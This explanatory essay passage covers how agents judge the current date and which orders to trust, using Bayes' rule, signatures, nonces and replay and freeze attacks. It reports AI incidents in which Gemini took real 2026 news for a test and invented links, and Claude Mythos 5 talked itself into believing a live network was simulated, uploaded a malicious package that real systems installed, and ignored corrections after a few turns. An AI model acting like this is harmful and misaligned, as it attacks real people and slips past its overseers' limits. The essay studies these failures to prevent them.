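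Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives. Before the model sees an article dated November 2025, there are three possibilities. It may really be November 2025, it may be earlier and somebody is faking the evidence, or it may be earlier and nobody is faking anything. The article rules out the third. If r and f are the starting probabilities of the first two, the probability that the later date is real becomes

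r × P(evidence if real) / [r × P(evidence if real) + f × P(evidence if faked)]

If the faker is so good that the evidence is equally likely in both cases, the likelihoods cancel and the result is r/(r + f). The table compares two agents that both give faking a starting probability of 0.05.

| | Agent that expects time to have passed | Agent that assumes it is still the year of its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
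| Later date is real | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Earlier date, faked evidence | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Earlier date, no faking | 0 | 0.94 |
| Belief in the later date after the evidence | 95% | 17% |

Both agents start out equally suspicious and see the same articles, but the second becomes 83 per cent sure that somebody is deceiving it. Its arithmetic is correct, but the 0.01 it assigned before seeing anything is wrong.

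More articles of the same kind won't help, because a faker who could produce one could produce the others too. The second agent needs evidence that is hard to fake. To be 95 per cent confident that the date is real, it needs evidence that is 95 times as likely to appear if the date is real as if it is fake. If search results meet that standard, turning on search is enough to change its conclusion.

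Developers can also correct a model's starting assumption about the date. If a model trained on data through 2024 assumes that people are using it about ten months after its cutoff, a date of November 2025 would fit that assumption.

The same correction would have helped Onoda. The enemy had a reason to fake the end of the war only while the war continued, so the chance of a trick could never exceed the chance that the war was still on. If wars like that one end at a rate of 0.2 per year, the chance that it was still on in 1959, fourteen years after the first leaflet, was about 6 per cent. Onoda should then have been at least 94 per cent sure that the war was over, even if a trickster could have imitated his brother perfectly.

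He had some evidence on the other side because islanders and police kept shooting at him, but they were shooting because of his raids. An agent that acts on an old belief can create new evidence for it, so it should ask whether other people are responding to its own behaviour.

### Taking a late date as a sign of a test

Access to search did not fully solve the problem in Gemini. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from early 2026, gives examples from Gemini 3.0 Pro with search turned on. When asked who led the Department of War, the model answered correctly, but in its reasoning it treated the 2026 news reports as satire or an alternate reality. On another question, it took the date in its instructions, 12 February 2026, as further evidence that someone was testing it.

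The answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main loss was time. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a worse result for another user. A coding agent offered to add references to the user's website and supplied links that did not exist, then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. No one tested whether the mistaken date caused the other errors in either case.

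Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a far more serious case, an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems. The model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the real internet. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.

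Early on, the model reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' calendars showed 2026 and it did not recognise the certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites), which were genuine. In a separate incident, an internal Anthropic model wondered whether it was inside a "FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA" of the internet.

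A date after a model's training cutoff is poor evidence of a test, because tests also take place after the cutoff. Real environments normally show the current date, and most staged ones probably do too. Suppose half of the environments a model meets are staged, and that all of the real ones and 80 per cent of the staged ones show the true date. Seeing the true date should then raise the model's belief that its environment is real from 50 to about 56 per cent.

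Two conflicting dates are much better evidence. *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* reports that the GPT-5 API gives the model the current date. When Andon Labs ran a simulation set on 10 August 2026, gpt-5-mini noticed that its system date was 17 September 2025 and planned to ask whether to simulate the later date. It was right to be suspicious, and asking was a sensible response.

It is unclear how much the date influenced Mythos 5. In July Anthropic thought the model had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that the model's own statements did not justify such a strong claim. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1 per cent of its actions.

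The researchers also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, and added evidence that the systems were real. With that evidence, the model acknowledged that they might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent, the same as without it. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. The date may therefore have been more an excuse for the attack than its cause, and a better estimate of the date might not have prevented it.

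A separate incident with Mythos 5 raised the same difficulty. In August, the UK government's AI Security Institute could not yet determine to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

The model could have concluded that it should stop without settling that question. It told researchers there was a 5 per cent probability that its target was real, then lowered the figure to at most 1 or 2 per cent when they asked why it was going ahead anyway. Under the act-or-wait rule, even a 2 per cent chance was too high to justify going ahead if attacking strangers would do more than fifty times as much harm as abandoning the exercise.

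### Forged, replayed and withheld messages

An agent that accepted every plausible message would be easy to hijack. In 2013 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys sent false GPS signals to a yacht in the Mediterranean, with permission, and steered it off course without setting off an alarm. Receivers also get the time from GPS, so an attacker can use the same method to give a vehicle a false date.

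Attackers can also forge orders. Operators can guard against this with a *digital signature*, a number they calculate from a message's exact text and a secret key. The vehicle carries a matching public key that can check signatures but can't create them. If anyone changes one character of the message, the check fails.

However, a signature doesn't stop an attacker from recording a genuine message and sending it again later. Suppose the last order our vehicle received was number 41. On day 10 of the silence, its operators sent order 42, telling it to wait at a northern anchorage, and on day 20 they cancelled that order with order 43. The vehicle received neither. On day 31 an attacker sends the vehicle a recording of order 42, which still has a valid signature.

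The vehicle could require each order to have a higher *sequence number* than the last one it accepted. That would stop anyone from replaying order 41, but the vehicle would still accept order 42, which it has never seen. A signed *timestamp* would show that order 42 was 21 days old, but not that the operators had since cancelled it.

To find out whether it has missed an order, the vehicle can send its operators a *nonce*, a random number that it uses only once. They sign a reply containing the nonce, the current time and the number of their latest order. No old recording can contain a number the vehicle has only just chosen, so the reply must be new. If the vehicle's last order was number 42 and the reply gives 43, the vehicle knows that order 43 exists and can ask for it.

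| Protection | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Someone with the secret key approved this exact text | When they approved it, whether it is true, or whether someone stole the key |
| Sequence number | Where the message comes in the series | How old it is, or whether a later one exists |
| Signed timestamp | When the sender's clock said the message was written | Whether either clock is right, or whether the order still stands |
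| Nonce in a signed reply | The sender replied after the question | Whether the contents are true, or whether anything changed after the reply |

Experts have overlooked replays too. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a method for giving two computers a shared secret key. A nonce let the computer that started the exchange check that the key was new, but the other computer had no way to check. Three years later, Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco pointed out that an attacker who had obtained an old key could replay the message that delivered it. They proposed adding timestamps to prevent this.

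A nonce requires two-way contact, so a submarine crew that only listens can't use one, and Voyager 1 would have to wait two days for the reply. These agents have to rely on sequence numbers and timestamps instead.

An attacker who can't forge or replay messages may still block new ones, so that the agent keeps following its last valid order. Designers of software-update systems call this a *freeze attack*. A common defence is for the publisher to sign a short-lived statement of the latest version and renew it even when nothing has changed. If the statement expires without a replacement, the computer can detect that it may be out of date. It can't determine whether the cause is an attacker or a broken link, but either way it can no longer rely on its old permission.

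A language model can't reliably verify a signature by reading it, so the software around it has to do these checks. That software also needs to keep the developer's instructions separate from text that anyone could have written. One reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wonders whether the model's disbelief about the date is a side effect of training it to resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, though nobody there has tested this. But the date normally comes from the developer's software, which an outsider can't easily alter, so a model has less reason to doubt it than a date on a web page.

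### Valid messages and a wrong clock

An agent that checks timestamps can end up rejecting genuine messages from its own operators. Kerberos, a widely used login system, typically refuses requests whose timestamps differ from its own clock by more than five minutes. Suppose our vehicle follows the same rule and a power failure sets its clock back thirty days. Every new message from its operators then appears to come from a month in the future, so the vehicle rejects them all, including the one that would correct its clock. If its clock had jumped forward instead, the vehicle would reject every new message as too old.

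The vehicle can use a nonce to correct its clock without checking the reply's timestamp against the time it already has. Suppose it sends a nonce and counts 40 seconds until it receives a signed reply that includes the nonce and gives the time as 09:00:00. The operators wrote the reply during those 40 seconds, so the time is now between 09:00:00 and 09:00:40. This works even if the vehicle has no record of the date, as long as it counts seconds correctly.

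The vehicle should never set its clock earlier than the latest signed timestamp it has accepted. Otherwise an attacker with a false GPS signal could turn the clock back and make expired orders look valid again. The vehicle should also confirm any large jump forward before applying it, because the jump could make its leases expire and trigger its fallback.

### How much proof an order needs

Some orders deserve more suspicion than others. Let q be the probability that an order is genuine, F the loss from obeying a forged one and G the loss from ignoring a genuine one. The vehicle should obey when

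q > F/(F + G)

If the order is to surface and call, obeying a forgery might waste 5 units of battery charge, while ignoring a genuine order might lose 100. The vehicle should obey if the order has at least a 5 per cent chance of being genuine. If the order is to hand all the vehicle's data to the next vessel that asks, obeying a forgery might lose 1,000, and the vehicle should obey only if the order is at least 91 per cent likely to be genuine.

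Onoda treated surrender as a single decision that required nearly complete proof. He could have stopped the raids first, while he looked for confirmation. That would have required much less proof than giving up his rifle, and it would have saved lives.

### Reconciling orders with what the agent has done

Even a genuine order may no longer make sense by the time it arrives. Order 41 told the vehicle to release an instrument outside the harbour and then survey the channel. The vehicle released the instrument on day 12. On day 31 it receives orders 42 and 43, which the operators wrote without knowing what it had done since order 41.

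| Order | Sent | What the operators assumed | What the vehicle should do on day 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42: keep the instrument aboard | Day 10 | The vehicle still had it | Report that it released the instrument on day 12 |
| 42: wait at the northern anchorage | Day 10 | The vehicle could receive the order | Ignore it, because order 43 cancels it |
| 43: leave the anchorage and survey the channel | Day 20 | The vehicle was at the anchorage | Report its real position and ask where to resume |

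The vehicle should read all the waiting orders before it carries out any of them. If it obeyed each one in turn, it would travel to the anchorage only to leave again. Urgent orders to stop a dangerous action are an exception, if stopping is safe.

The vehicle should then send its operators a short report covering the last order it received before the silence, what it has done since, its present condition, and anything it can't undo. To judge each action fairly, the operators need to consider what the vehicle had received when it acted. Releasing the instrument on day 12 was correct under order 41, even though the operators had already changed their minds.

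When the vehicle and its operators disagree, the operators' latest order should normally decide what the vehicle tries to achieve, and the most recent reliable observation should decide what it believes. For example, if the operators send the vehicle to the harbour because the harbour master reported it open on day 28, but the vehicle's sonar detects a barrier on day 31, the vehicle should keep the harbour as its goal, report the barrier and stay out.

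Operators can prevent some conflicts by writing orders that remain safe when they arrive late or twice. "Go to a depth of 50 metres" has the same result however often the vehicle obeys it, but "descend 20 metres" takes the vehicle deeper each time. An order can also include the condition it depends on, as in "if the instrument is still aboard, bring it home".

Software can sometimes merge two sets of changes automatically. In 2007, Amazon's engineers described how their storage system, Dynamo, let customers keep changing their shopping carts during network failures and combined the different versions afterwards. This preserved every item customers had added but sometimes brought back one they had deleted, which they could easily delete again. But if the operators' order is to keep an instrument aboard and it is already on the seabed, merging is impossible and the operators have to make a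 new plan.

The agent must also keep following a correction after accepting it. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. For an agent like this, one correction when contact resumes may not be enough, so the software should repeat it before each action that could do serious harm.
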